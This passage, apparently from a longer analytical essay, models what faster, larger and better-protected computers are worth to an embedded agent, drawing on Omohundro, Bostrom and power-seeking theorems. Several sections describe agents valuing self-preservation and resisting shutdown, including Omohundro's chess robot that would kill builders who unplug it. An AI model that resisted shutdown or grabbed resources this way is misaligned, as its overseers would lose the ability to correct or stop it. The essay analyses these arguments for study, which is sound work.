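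This rule holds for any shape of curve, as long as the quality of a decision depends only on the number of operations and the loss is the same for each second of delay. To apply it, an agent needs to know only how long it usually thinks and how much it loses per second. If its thinking rarely delays anything, extra speed is worth almost nothing to it.

### Speeds at which small gains are worthless

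At speeds below 0.2, thinking adds less than 2 units a second even at the start, so the agent should act at once. Doubling its speed from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth nothing, because it should still act at once. Doubling it again, from 0.2 to 0.4, is worth 15.3 units. The curve is flat up to 0.2, gets steeper until about 0.33, and only then shows the diminishing returns Omohundro expects.

The delivery robot's curve has a sharper step. The robot needs a speed of 1.5 billion operations a second to finish its bridge plan within two minutes, in time to reach the bridge. At any lower speed it takes the detour and scores 75. At 1.5 billion it scores 88, and an infinitely fast processor would raise that only to 90. Upgrading from 1 to 1.4 billion is therefore worth nothing, while upgrading from 1.4 to 1.5 billion is worth 13 minutes of delivery time. Problems with deadlines, or with answers that are useless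 until they are complete, tend to produce steps like this.

Steps can mislead an agent that buys compute by comparing slopes with prices. Suppose the agent of the running example can rent speed for each decision. At a rent of 3.75 units for every billion operations a second, the slope of the curve equals the rent at speed 4. The agent pays 15 units and keeps 65, the most it can get. At a rent of 60, the slope equals the rent at a speed of about 0.61, where the agent would pay about 36.6 units for a decision with a net value of only 30.7. It would lose about 6 units, so it should rent nothing and act at once. Matching the slope to the price finds the best speed only when renting is worthwhile, so the agent must also check that renting beats not renting.

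### When other tasks are waiting

Speed benefits the agent with a queue of tasks differently, by letting it finish each task sooner and move on to the next. At speed 2 it thinks for 5.7 seconds about each task instead of 8.6, and earns 6.36 units a second instead of 4.24. At speed 8 it thinks for 2.4 seconds and earns 11.5 units a second.

The agent can't earn more than 20 units a second, however fast its processor, because a perfect decision is worth 100 units and takes 5 seconds to carry out. As its processor gets faster, the agent spends a larger share of its time on physical work, so it gains more from speeding that work up. At speed 1, doubling the processor's speed raises earnings from 4.24 to 6.36 units a second, while halving the time each task takes to carry out raises them only to 5.31. At speed 8, halving the time each task takes to carry out helps more, raising earnings from 11.5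 to 17.8, while doubling the processor's speed raises them only to 14.0.

### Balancing the parts of a machine

The resource balance principle applies both to an agent's choice between processors and arms and to how it divides its thinking time between problems. In his Stanford talk, Omohundro derives the principle from a software problem.

A program that uses more memory can often run faster. Its author can write separate versions of a loop for different kinds of data, or store the answers to common questions so the program doesn't recompute them. In the extreme case, the whole program becomes a table of answers. These tricks have diminishing returns, since an author uses the most effective ones first.

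Suppose two programs share a memory of size S, and the aim is to keep their total running time as short as possible. If the first program gets x, the second gets S − x, and the total is T₁(x) + T₂(S − x). At the best division, moving a little memory from one program to the other changes nothing, so the derivative of the total with respect to x is zero:

T₁′(x) = T₂′(S − x).

The total running time of two programs that share memory is lowest when a little more memory would save each program the same amount of time. For example, suppose the programs take 16/x and 4/x seconds when they have x gigabytes, and they share 6 gigabytes. An equal split gives a total of 6.7 seconds. The best split gives the first program 4 gigabytes and the second 2, for a total of 6 seconds. With that split, a little extra memory would save either program time at a rate of one second per gigabyte.

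Omohundro compares this to two gases on either side of a movable piston, which slides until the pressures are equal. A body has limited room for a heart and lungs, and if a slightly larger heart would help more than slightly larger lungs, the heart should take some of the lungs' space. Similarly, an agent that has learned something about tigers that might save its life should keep that memory in full. It can compress less useful memories and delete the record of an event that will never happen again.

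The calculation also gives the value of extra memory. With 7 gigabytes, the two programs could finish in 5.1 seconds, so the extra gigabyte saves about 0.9 seconds. If each second of delay loses 2 units, the agent gains 1.7 units each time it runs them. It can then compare a gigabyte of memory with a faster processor at the same price and buy whichever gives the larger gain. Omohundro extends the principle to the rest of the machine, including the network, power supply and cooling.

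However, the principle assumes that returns diminish and that the agent can divide its budget as finely as it likes. But hardware comes in whole units, and a model too large for memory may gain nothing from half the extra memory it needs. In such cases the agent has to compare complete designs.

### Bostrom's three goals

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) makes a similar but more cautious argument, called the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some means are useful for many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent has to resist. Most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

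Three of the goals on his list concern compute:

- Cognitive enhancement means improving one's own rationality and intelligence, which tends to lead to better decisions.
- Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into valued outputs. Bostrom's example is a software agent that looks for better algorithms so that its mental functions run faster on the hardware it already has.
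- Resource acquisition means getting more of the inputs. Among the uses Bostrom gives for extra computational resources is running a superintelligence, an agent far more capable than any human, at greater speed and for longer.

On this scheme, an agent that buys a faster processor is acquiring resources, and one that rewrites its program to need half as many operations is perfecting its technology. Either change is also cognitive enhancement if the agent uses the gain to make better decisions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a summary of both men's arguments, instead lists increases in hardware power under technological perfection. That fits an agent that designs a better chip, but adding more chips of the same kind doesn't improve any technology.

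In the running example, the agent's best net value rises from 47.8 to 67.0 whether it buys a second processor or halves the number of operations its program needs. But the processor uses electricity for as long as it runs, while the better program takes effort only to find and install. That effort can be large. In his Stanford talk, Omohundro describes a program of Hutter's that spends almost all its time running the best method it knows and the rest searching for a proof that another method is faster. On large enough problems, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible method. Omohundro says the result isn't directly practical.

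An agent that rewrites its own software may also change its goals by accident, and it would then work against its present goals for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expects agents to study themselves carefully before making such changes, which adds to the work each one requires. Buying hardware mostly avoids this risk.

Bostrom argues that even an agent with modest interests may keep acquiring resources. A superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use matter from elsewhere to build computers that work out better ways of using the resources at home. Each new computer would help less than the one before, but Bostrom expects distant resources to become easier to reach once the agent can build probes that copy themselves. In the running example, doubling the agent's speed from 16 to 32 is worth only 2.9 units a decision, but it is still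 worthwhile if it costs 1.

The conclusion therefore depends on costs falling at least as fast as benefits. Bostrom accepts that agents without cheap ways to collect resources may often find that more resources aren't worth the investment, and he gives reasons why an agent might even prefer to be less intelligent. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the wider appeal to instrumental convergence.

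### When to buy

An agent that is considering an upgrade has to add up its benefits over every decision it will improve. The net value of the upgrade is

(number of future decisions) × (gain per decision) − price − (loss from the time spent acquiring it).

Suppose the agent in the running example can double its speed from 1 to 2 for a price of 100 units. Fitting the new processor delays one decision by a minute, which loses another 120 units, so the total cost is 220. The gain per decision is 19.2, so the upgrade is worthwhile if the agent will make at least 12 more decisions. If the agent doesn't know how many it will make, it should use the expected number. An agent that expects someone to switch it off soon therefore has less reason to invest in hardware.

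The agent with a queue loses 254 units of earnings during the minute it spends on the upgrade. Afterwards it earns an extra 2.12 units a second, so it recovers the loss in two minutes. While the queue lasts, it loses 127 units for each minute it delays the upgrade. This supports Omohundro's claim that agents will want to improve themselves quickly. But the price may fall while the agent waits. If the processor gets cheaper by more than 127 units a minute, the agent should wait until the price falls more slowly. People make the same calculation when they put off buying a computer because next year's will be better.

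Discounting, which means counting distant benefits for less than near ones, also lowers the value of an upgrade whose benefits take years to exceed the resources spent on it. Bostrom notes that an agent with a very high discount rate might decide against developing a technology for this reason. He argues that discounting need not eventually stop an agent from expanding, however. The resources it could reach far in the future are worth almost nothing to it now, but the effort of reaching them also lies far in the future, and the agent discounts that effort at the same rate. Discounting therefore makes an investment less worthwhile only when the benefits come after the spending.

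### Speed, total operations and patience

All the gains in the running example come from speed, because the agent loses 2 units for each second it waits. A larger computer does not always provide that speed. Adding processors speeds up work that they can share, but some computations need the result of one step before they can start the next. Suppose a fifth of the agent's work has to be done in sequence like this. Ten processors would then finish the same work 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of processors could finish it more than five times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. The ten processors raise the agent's best net value from 47.8 to 78.3, whereas a single processor ten times as fast would raise it to 90.2.

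A patient agent loses nothing by waiting. Its decision is worth 100(1 − exp(−W/10)) after W billion operations, however long they take. It should therefore want a machine that will keep running for a long time and use little of whatever limits its total number of operations, which is often energy.

A patient agent may have reason to run slowly to save energy. Omohundro points out in his Stanford talk that physical operations can, in principle, waste less energy when performed slowly enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a battery holds 100 joules and that a billion operations use 10s joules at a speed of s billion operations per second. At speed 1 the battery lasts for 10 billion operations, and the decision is worth 63 units. At speed 0.25 it lasts for 40 billion, and the decision is worth 98 units but takes 160 seconds. An agent that loses nothing by waiting should run as slowly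 as it can. If each second of delay loses 2 units, the agent should run at a speed of about 1 and act after about nine seconds.

A very patient agent might have a reason to delay all its computing for a long time. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information produces at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is a physical constant, so erasing bits takes less energy in colder surroundings. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie*, argue that an advanced civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible might store its resources and lie dormant until the universe had cooled. They estimate that it could then perform about 10^30 times as many operations, and they suggest that such dormancy could explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer dormancy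 of some animals. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply that Sandberg and his colleagues assume a computer can get rid of its disorder only by passing it to the background radiation that fills space. The universe today contains many systems that are far from their maximum disorder, and a computer can pass its disorder to them at a rate of one bit for each bit it erases, whatever the temperature of space. If they are right, a patient agent would gain nothing by waiting for the universe to cool.

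## Protecting the processors

An agent can lose the computer it has bought. Processors burn out, slow down or start to make errors, and other agents can switch them off or tamper with them. An embedded agent has to plan for these risks, which a Cartesian model leaves out.

### Existence, goals and the capacity to think

Omohundro expects a chess-playing robot to try hard to avoid being destroyed or turned off, because it could then play no more games. He also expects it to protect its utility function. Bostrom likewise lists self-preservation and the preservation of final goals as separate aims. He considers preserving goals more fundamental, since software can switch bodies and copy itself.

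An agent can lose much of its ability to think even if its program and goals stay intact. Suppose dust clogs the cooling fan in the running example, and the processor drops from speed 1 to speed 0.5 to avoid overheating. The best net value of each decision then falls from 47.8 to 23.3. A corrupted processor can do more harm than a slow one, because the agent may act confidently on a wrong answer.

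An agent wants to keep its capacity to think only as long as its goals are safe from tampering. Omohundro imagines an arsonist who changes a book-loving agent into one that burns books. A faster processor would now help the agent burn more books, so a slow processor would be better for the original goal, and a broken one would be better still.

### What protection is worth

Suppose the agent in the running example has 50 decisions ahead of it and a 1 percent chance of losing all its computing power before the first. At speed 1, the 50 decisions have a total net value of about 2,390 units. The risk lowers their expected value by 1 percent, or about 23.9 units, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as that to remove it.

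If the agent has a backup that runs at half speed, an accident costs it only 24.5 units a decision, and protecting the main processor is worth 12.2 units. A fireproof case that costs 15 units is therefore a good purchase without the backup and a bad one with it. In general, protection is worth

The value of protecting processors equals the reduction in the chance of losing them, multiplied by the number of decisions left and by the amount the loss would lower the net value per decision.

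At speed 1, an agent usually has less reason to protect its processors than to get more compute. Doubling its speed adds 19.2 units to each decision, which is worth more than removing a risk of total loss unless that risk exceeds 40 percent. At speed 16, another doubling adds only 2.9 units, while a total loss would take away 93.3, so protection is worth more once the risk exceeds about 3 percent. Losing half its processors would take only 5 units per decision from the faster agent. An agent with a larger computer has less reason to protect any one part of it and more reason to prevent a total loss.

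If somebody is certain to switch the agent off, preventing it is worth the full 2,390 units. Omohundro describes a chess robot whose builders keep trying to unplug it, and he concludes that it would be motivated to kill them, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. The formula supports his reasoning if the agent has that goal and a workable way to resist, but not if its goals put enough weight on the harm to the builders.

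### Hardening, spares and distance

Omohundro expects agents to harden themselves physically and to store their data redundantly, with error detection. Damage is usually local, so he also expects them to spread their information over several places. These measures all take resources that the agent could use for thinking, so they compete with the efficiency drive.

The conflict is smaller when the protective hardware can also do useful work. Suppose the agent has two processors of speed 1. If it keeps one as an idle spare, it runs at speed 1. If it uses both, and they can share the work perfectly, it runs at speed 2 and gains 19.2 units per decision. When one processor fails, a program that can continue on the other drops back to speed 1, so the agent loses nothing by using both.

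A program that needs both processors at once is more fragile, because it stops if either one fails. Even then, the agent should keep an idle spare only if each processor has more than a 17 percent chance of failing. Above that threshold, the risk that either processor fails outweighs the advantage of speed.

Keeping the machines far apart protects against accidents that would destroy both. If two full-speed machines fail independently, each with a 1 percent probability, the chance of losing both is 0.01 percent and the expected loss over 50 decisions is 0.24 units. If they share a room and a fire would destroy both, the expected loss is 23.9 units. Moving one machine to another city is therefore worth almost 23.7 units. But if the agent has to wait a quarter of a second on each decision while the machines synchronise, it loses 25 units in total. In that case it should leave them together,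 or synchronise them while it is acting.

Bostrom's argument for acquiring ever more resources also covers backup systems and defences, but the returns on these fall very quickly. If each machine faces an independent 1 percent risk, a third machine is worth at most 0.24 units to an agent with 50 decisions ahead, but nearly 5 billion units to one with a trillion such decisions.

### Software that can move

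Bostrom's remark about duplicates implies a limit on how much any particular machine can matter. An agent that can copy its program to another computer needs enough compute somewhere, but it has no reason to prefer the processor it started on unless its final goal involves that processor specifically.

A machine that the agent can replace is worth protecting only up to the cost of replacing it. If a new processor of the same speed costs 220 units including fitting, as the earlier upgrade to speed 2 did, then removing a 1 percent risk of losing the old one is worth 2.2 units instead of 23.9. The agent should take more care of anything it would need to replace the machine, such as the only copy of its program or the money for a new processor.

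Omohundro argues that an agent with copies will still usually want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of theirs. That is a good reason to doubt a proxy, or a copy that has been learning separately for years, but a weak reason to doubt an exact copy made a moment ago, since any flaw in the copy's goals is probably in the original's too.

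### How the risk of interruption shortens thinking

A threat to its hardware also affects how long an agent should think. Suppose that delay costs the agent nothing in itself, but that in each second there is a small probability *h* of an interruption that wipes out the decision. This probability is called the hazard. The chance of still running after t seconds is exp(−ht), so at speed 1 the decision has an expected worth of

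100 exp(−ht)(1 − exp(−t/10)).

Another second of thought improves the decision by 10 exp(−t/10) units. It also risks the worth the decision already has, at an expected loss of 100h(1 − exp(−t/10)). The agent should stop when the two are equal, which gives

t = 10 ln(1 + 1/(10h)).

| Hazard per second | Seconds of thought | Worth if not interrupted | Chance of no interruption | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
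| 0.01 | 24.0 | 90.9 | 79% | 71.5 |
| 0.02 | 17.9 | 83.3 | 70% | 58.2 |
| 0.04 | 12.5 | 71.4 | 61% | 43.3 |
| 0.10 | 6.9 | 50.0 | 50% | 25.0 |

If each second of delay loses a large enough fixed amount, the agent should act at once. If the only danger is interruption, it should think for at least a moment however high the hazard, because it has almost nothing to lose when it begins. When each second of delay loses 2 units whether or not an interruption comes, a hazard of 0.02 shortens the best thinking time from 16.1 seconds to 9.9.

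The effect of the hazard depends on its ratio to the agent's speed. An agent that runs twice as fast finishes the same computation in half the time, so it is exposed to the hazard for half as long. At a hazard of 0.04, doubling the speed and halving the hazard each raise the expected worth from 43.3 to 58.2, so the agent should buy whichever is cheaper.

A warning that computing is about to stop can be valuable to an agent. Russell and Subramanian distinguish announced deadlines from unannounced ones, such as when a researcher keeps improving a paper while a rival may publish first. They analyse only the announced kind, and for a constant hazard they give an efficient way to find the best sequence of procedures. In the running example, an agent that gets a warning just in time to act can think until the warning comes. At a hazard of 0.02, this raises its expected worth from 58.2 to 83.3,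 so an alarm on a failing power supply would be worth up to 25 units a decision. Current language models also do worse when cut short. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports worse answers after earlier interruptions, and Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez found in *Late but Valuable* (2026) that one model's late answers were worth about five times as much as its punctual ones.

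#### Saving work

An agent can also lose less work to interruptions by saving its partial results. Suppose it saves every T seconds, each save takes C seconds, and interruptions come μ seconds apart on average. Each interruption then destroys about T/2 seconds of work, so the agent loses a fraction C/T + T/(2μ) of its time. This loss is smallest when T = √(2Cμ). *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015), a paper on large scientific computations, credits John Young and John Daly with closed-form approximations of the best interval.

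*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Meta that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours in a training run on 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips companies use to train large AI models. If saving the run's progress took one minute, the best interval between saves would be about 18 minutes, and the run would still lose 11 percent of its time to saving and redoing work lost in failures.

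### Checking the hardware

Saving its work protects the agent well when a failure stops the machine, because the agent then knows to restore the saved copy. But a faulty processor sometimes returns a wrong result without any sign of an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. By the time anyone notices, the saved copy may also contain the error.

The remedy for silent errors is to check results as well as save them. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows how often to do each. When a check takes longer than a save, the machine should save several times for every check, with the check just before the last save in each cycle. That save is then reliable, so the machine never has to go back further than the end of the previous cycle.

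Checking processors is difficult because many faults are intermittent. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

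An agent also cannot test a processor once and then trust it. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into use, and 40 percent appeared after about a year. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs. Error-correcting memory did not help, because the errors occurred in the arithmetic.

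#### What a check costs

The simplest check is to compute everything twice and compare the results. On one processor this halves the agent's effective speed, so in the running example the net value falls from 47.8 to 23.3. If a corrupted decision is merely worthless, checking is worthwhile only when nearly a third of decisions would otherwise be corrupted. If a corrupted decision would do 5,000 units of harm, that threshold falls to about 0.5 percent.

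Some checks take less computation because they use the structure of the problem. When a computer multiplies two matrices, which are grids of numbers, the row sums of the answer must equal the first matrix multiplied by the row sums of the second. For grids of 1,000 by 1,000, this test takes a few million operations, compared with about two billion for the multiplication itself. But AI training uses low-precision numbers, so ordinary rounding can make the two sides differ when nothing is wrong.

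AEGIS, the system Lei and colleagues built, therefore works in two stages. It runs quick tests alongside the training and, when a result looks suspicious, compares or repeats the computation while the GPUs would otherwise be idle. Over 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and it slowed training by 0.86 percent. By the rule for small changes in speed, this slowdown would lose the agent in the running example 0.28 units per decision. If the agent repeats any decision that fails the check, catching an error is worth 47.8 units, so the check is worthwhile when more than about 0.6 percent of decisions would otherwise go wrong.

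Real processors are far more reliable than that. Eighteen incidents in 35 million hours is about one every two million hours, so a single GPU would run for more than two centuries, on average, before having one. A job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days, which agrees with the Gemini team's estimate of one every one to two weeks, quoted in *TrainSDC* (2026). An agent with a single processor can usually ignore silent errors, but one that spreads its thinking over thousands has to give up some of the extra speed to check for them.

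Finding the faulty part can take more compute than the errors waste. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a defect shows up in one replay out of 10,000, locating it by repeating the work uses about 2.9 times the compute of the whole training run, while retraining after the errors uses about 1.5 percent of the run's compute. Their system narrows the search by comparing two halves of the cluster on identical inputs, because no single GPU can be assumed to be sound.

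The agent also has to choose which results to check. *TrainSDC* reports that some training errors fade while others bias later updates and do lasting damage, and that the largest immediate deviation is not always the most harmful. An error in a calculation used once spoils one of the agent's 50 remaining decisions, but an error in its stored knowledge may spoil all of them, so it should check what it writes to long-term memory more carefully.

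#### Tampering

Someone who tampers with a processor can choose which results to alter, so the average failure rate gives the agent little guidance. An intruder who controls the processor can also falsify both runs of a repeated computation. To check a result, the agent needs a second machine that the intruder does not control, and it has to wait for that machine's answer.

Checking a random sample of results takes less computation than checking every result. If the agent checks a tenth of its results, an intruder who alters 20 of them has about a 12 percent chance of escaping notice, but one who alters a single result has a 90 percent chance. The agent should therefore always check its most important decisions. Omohundro also expects agents to invest in computer security, which keeps intruders out and so leaves less to check.

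### When there is nothing to protect

By the formula for the value of protection, removing the 1 percent risk is worth only 1.4 units when three decisions are left. It is worth nothing when none are left, because the agent then has no use for its processor. Bostrom points out that an agent with a modest goal may not reach this point. An agent that wants to make 32 paperclips could keep checking its count after making them, as long as it has nothing better to do. But the value of further checks shrinks quickly, and so does the amount the agent would give up to keep its processor.

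Protection is also worth nothing to an agent if an equally good substitute with the same goal is sure to take over. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence. The less the agent trusts the substitute, the more protection is worth. Suppose the substitute runs at the same speed and has a 90 percent chance of sharing the agent's goal, and that its decisions are worthless if it doesn't. Removing the 1 percent risk to the agent's own processor is then worth 2.4 units, compared with 23.9 without a substitute. If the chance of a shared goal is 99 percent, removing the risk is worth 0.24 units.

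If the substitute runs at speed 2, its decisions have an expected net value of 60.3 even at 90 percent trust, compared with 47.8 for the agent's own. The agent does better by handing over the decisions and keeping its own processor as the backup. Protecting the substitute's processor against a 1 percent risk of failure is then worth 6.2 units to the agent.

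## What models with a separate agent leave out

An embedded agent can gain by thinking for less time, getting a better computer, and protecting the one it has. Cartesian models, which treat the agent as separate from its environment, leave out some of these gains. Two standard examples show which ones.

Two models with a separate agent are AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, and the Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

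| Reason to act | AIXI | Optimal policy in a Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| Get money or keep options open | Yes, if it leads to reward | Yes, for most goals in many environments |
| Get a faster or larger computer to think with | No | No |
| Stop thinking early | No | No |
| Save results to use again | No | No |
| Prevent damage to the processor | Only if the damage lowers reward directly | Only if the damage lowers reward or removes options |

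Money and options matter in both models because they change what the agent can make happen, and a computer can matter for the same reason. AIXI might buy a warehouse of processors to run its factories or to rent out, but it would have no use for them in its own thinking.

AIXI and an optimal policy already take the best action given what the agent has observed, so more computing cannot improve their choices. Computing faster does not help either, because these models are turn-based and the environment does not change until the agent has chosen. An agent that takes a century to choose does as well as one that takes a second, and it has no reason to stop computing early. Orseau and Ring point out that a real machine built to AIXI's design would compute forever and never act.

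In the running example, these agents correspond to one with an infinitely fast processor. Even at speed 1,000, the agent thinks for less than a tenth of a second and nets 99.8 units. Doubling its speed would add less than 0.1 units.

### Agents that already choose perfectly

Omohundro's theorems that rational systems will seek resources and resist shutdown assume a mind outside its environment. Yet on a slide about self-improvement, Omohundro says that every limited AI will want to improve itself, while fully rational systems "have no need". He writes that, for a chess robot, more resources mean "more and better chess". But a fully rational robot already plays the best possible move, so more resources could only help it play more games, while a robot with a limited processor could also use them to play better.

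Omohundro extends his account of limited minds to cover actions that increase an agent's computing resources. He also expects limited systems to have the same drives as fully rational ones. That is plausible for the drives to acquire money and to stay switched on, but the drive for compute cannot come from the theorems about fully rational agents, because those agents don't have it.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proves a related result about agents that can rewrite themselves. At each step, his agent picks an action and the policy it will use from then on. He assumes that the agent has enough computing power to calculate the value of every choice exactly, that the environment affects it only through observations, and that it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Under these assumptions, the agent never changes its policy.

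The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some action a different policy would do strictly better than the agent's own. Then it must also do strictly better after at least one possible next observation. But at that point the agent's own policy already picks the best available action and the best policy to follow it, so nothing can do better. Hibbard presents this result as a baseline and notes that the proof does not apply to an agent that can only approximate the best choice.

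An idealised agent also has no reason to save its results. AIXI maximises reward without taking its own computation into account, and Sunehag observes that this leaves out the savings from working something out once and reusing it. Some chess programs, for example, use an endgame table, a stored list of results for positions with few pieces left. Building the table takes a lot of computing but saves computing in every later game, so it is worth the memory for an ordinary program. AIXI would gain nothing from the table, because recomputing those positions doesn't lower its reward.

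### Options as resources

Two formal papers set out to make the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom precise. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there. They draw many possible reward functions at random, find how much an optimal policy could collect from the state for each one, and take the average:

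POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function, V\*(s) is the most reward any policy can collect under R starting from state s, and γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot change. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With ten states to choose from, all one step away, its power is 10/11.

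Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies tend to keep options open in environments with a certain kind of symmetry. Suppose going right gives the agent a copy of every option it would have by going left, plus some others. For each reward function that makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards between matching states gives one that makes right the better choice, so most reward functions favour going right. Shutdown is often like going left, because it leaves the agent fewer options. Suppose shutdown leads to one permanent state, while an agent that stays on can reach any of three others. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward and the four states' rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, shutdown is best for only a quarter of the possible reward functions.

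Options, money and staying switched on all add to power in this sense, but better thinking does not. If an agent has the same options in two states, both states have the same power, even if its processor is fast in one and slow in the other.

This measure of power can rank states wrongly for a limited agent. Suppose an agent has ten options but time to work out the rewards of only two. It takes the better of those two, or an unexamined option if both are below average, and its average reward is 0.71. In another state it has three options and time to examine them all, and its average reward is 0.75. The first state has more power, 0.91 against 0.75, but the limited agent does better in the second. If the agent with ten options could examine four of them, its average would rise to 0.81. If it had a hundred options but could still examine only two, its average would stay at 0.71.

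Turner and colleagues note that their results concern optimal policies, and they hoped later work would extend them to learned ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) partly does this. It extends the argument that agents tend to keep options open beyond Markov decision processes to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. But the theorems still compare larger and smaller sets of outcomes for a given way of deciding, so they don't give the value of a better one.

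#### Resources that unlock actions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) instead models the universe as a set of regions. An agent assigns its resources to these regions, and the resources in a region determine which actions it can take there. The agent's utility depends on the final state of the regions, and it follows the best feasible sequence of actions.

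A resource in this model is anything that unlocks an action. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a sequence of actions in a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns at least the resources it uses. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and the resources from a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal strategy interferes with that region.

In the toy universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can permanently destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions contain enough 0s, it destroys all the bits, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about.

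In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, resources are valuable only for the actions they make possible. This supports the argument that an agent would take energy and matter, but it means that a processor that unlocks no new action is worth nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognise this, and suggest that a version with limited agents might reveal further convergent instrumental goals, including incentives to acquire computing power and to learn logical truths that are hard to compute. As a stopgap, they consider an agent whose actions take effect only once every hundred turns unless it gets resources that let it act more often. They call such devices "somewhat ad hoc". This one would represent quicker reactions, but the agent would still choose perfectly each time.

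Both papers mention a scenario by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, turns the whole planet into computers to search for a proof. The machine needs the computers only because it doesn't know what to write. Neither model can produce this behaviour for that reason. Writing out a proof is a sequence of actions, so if a proof exists and the agent is able to write it, an optimal policy starts writing it at once.

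### Knowing more and computing more

Some researchers use causal influence diagrams to work out which parts of a situation an agent has reason to change. A diagram shows variables, decisions and utilities as points, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent observes the variable before it chooses.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) distinguishes variables an agent has an incentive to control from variables it has an incentive to respond to. The distinction builds on two older ideas, value of information and value of control. A variable has positive value of information if the agent could get more utility by observing it before deciding, and positive value of control if the agent could get more by setting it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) argues that an incentive should predict behaviour,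 so an agent has an incentive to control only what it can influence. *Agent Incentives* (2021) adds that the arrows in a causal diagram must match the real causes, because two diagrams can give identical probabilities for everything while only one shows the right incentives.

These definitions assume that the agent makes the best decision it can, given what it observes. Suppose a modeller adds the delivery robot's processor speed to a diagram, with an arrow into the robot's choice of road. The arrow means only that the robot knows how fast its processor is. The robot in the diagram chooses the best road at any speed, so the diagram leaves out any improvement in the choice from a faster processor.

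The value of information doesn't measure the value of computing either. The delivery robot's map and the bridge's closing time determine which road is fastest, so in a diagram where the robot observes both, learning the fastest road has no value. But the real robot needs 180 billion operations to work it out. If someone told the slow robot to take the bridge, it would deliver after 10 minutes instead of 25, so the answer is worth 15 units to it.

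The 2019 paper does include a case in which an agent could improve its own decision by controlling a step count, because the count would then give it better information. Fixing the count at any one value would not help. The agent gains by learning something new, whereas a faster processor can help an agent that has already observed everything relevant.

A modeller can represent buying a processor by adding a variable for when the plan is ready, between processor speed and delivery time. The robot then has an incentive to control the processor's speed. However, the modeller has to specify how speed affects the plan, and the robot decides instantly and with perfect judgement whether to buy.

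### Putting the clock and the hardware into the environment

A defender of Cartesian models could generalise that remedy. The environment's state can include anything, so it can include the time and the condition of the agent's processor. The agent would then lose reward by acting late and would want faster hardware, without any change to the boundary between agent and environment.

A modeller can recover part of the value of compute by adding a clock and a processor speed to the states and specifying when the agent acts. Suppose it acts after 16.1 seconds at speed 1 and 11.5 seconds at speed 2, as in the running example, and each second of delay still loses 2 units. The optimal policy makes a perfect decision, worth 100 units, at either speed. Its net value is therefore 67.8 units at speed 1 and 77.0 at speed 2, so the faster processor is worth 9.2 units.

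The faster processor is really worth 19.2 units, because it also improves the decision by 10. If the extra speed cost 15 units a decision, the agent should pay for it, but the modeller would conclude that it should not. The error is larger for a patient agent. If delay does not matter to the agent, the faster processor has no value in the model. But if the agent's battery allows 10 billion operations, its decision is worth 63.2 units, and 20 billion operations would raise that to 86.5.

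A damaged processor is also hard to represent. If it only runs slowly, the modeller can lengthen the delay. If it returns wrong answers, the modeller has to treat the fault as something that changes the action after the policy has chosen correctly, like faulty steering in a car. But a driver with faulty steering still knows where the car should be going and can try to correct it, while an agent with a faulty processor may not know that anything is wrong.

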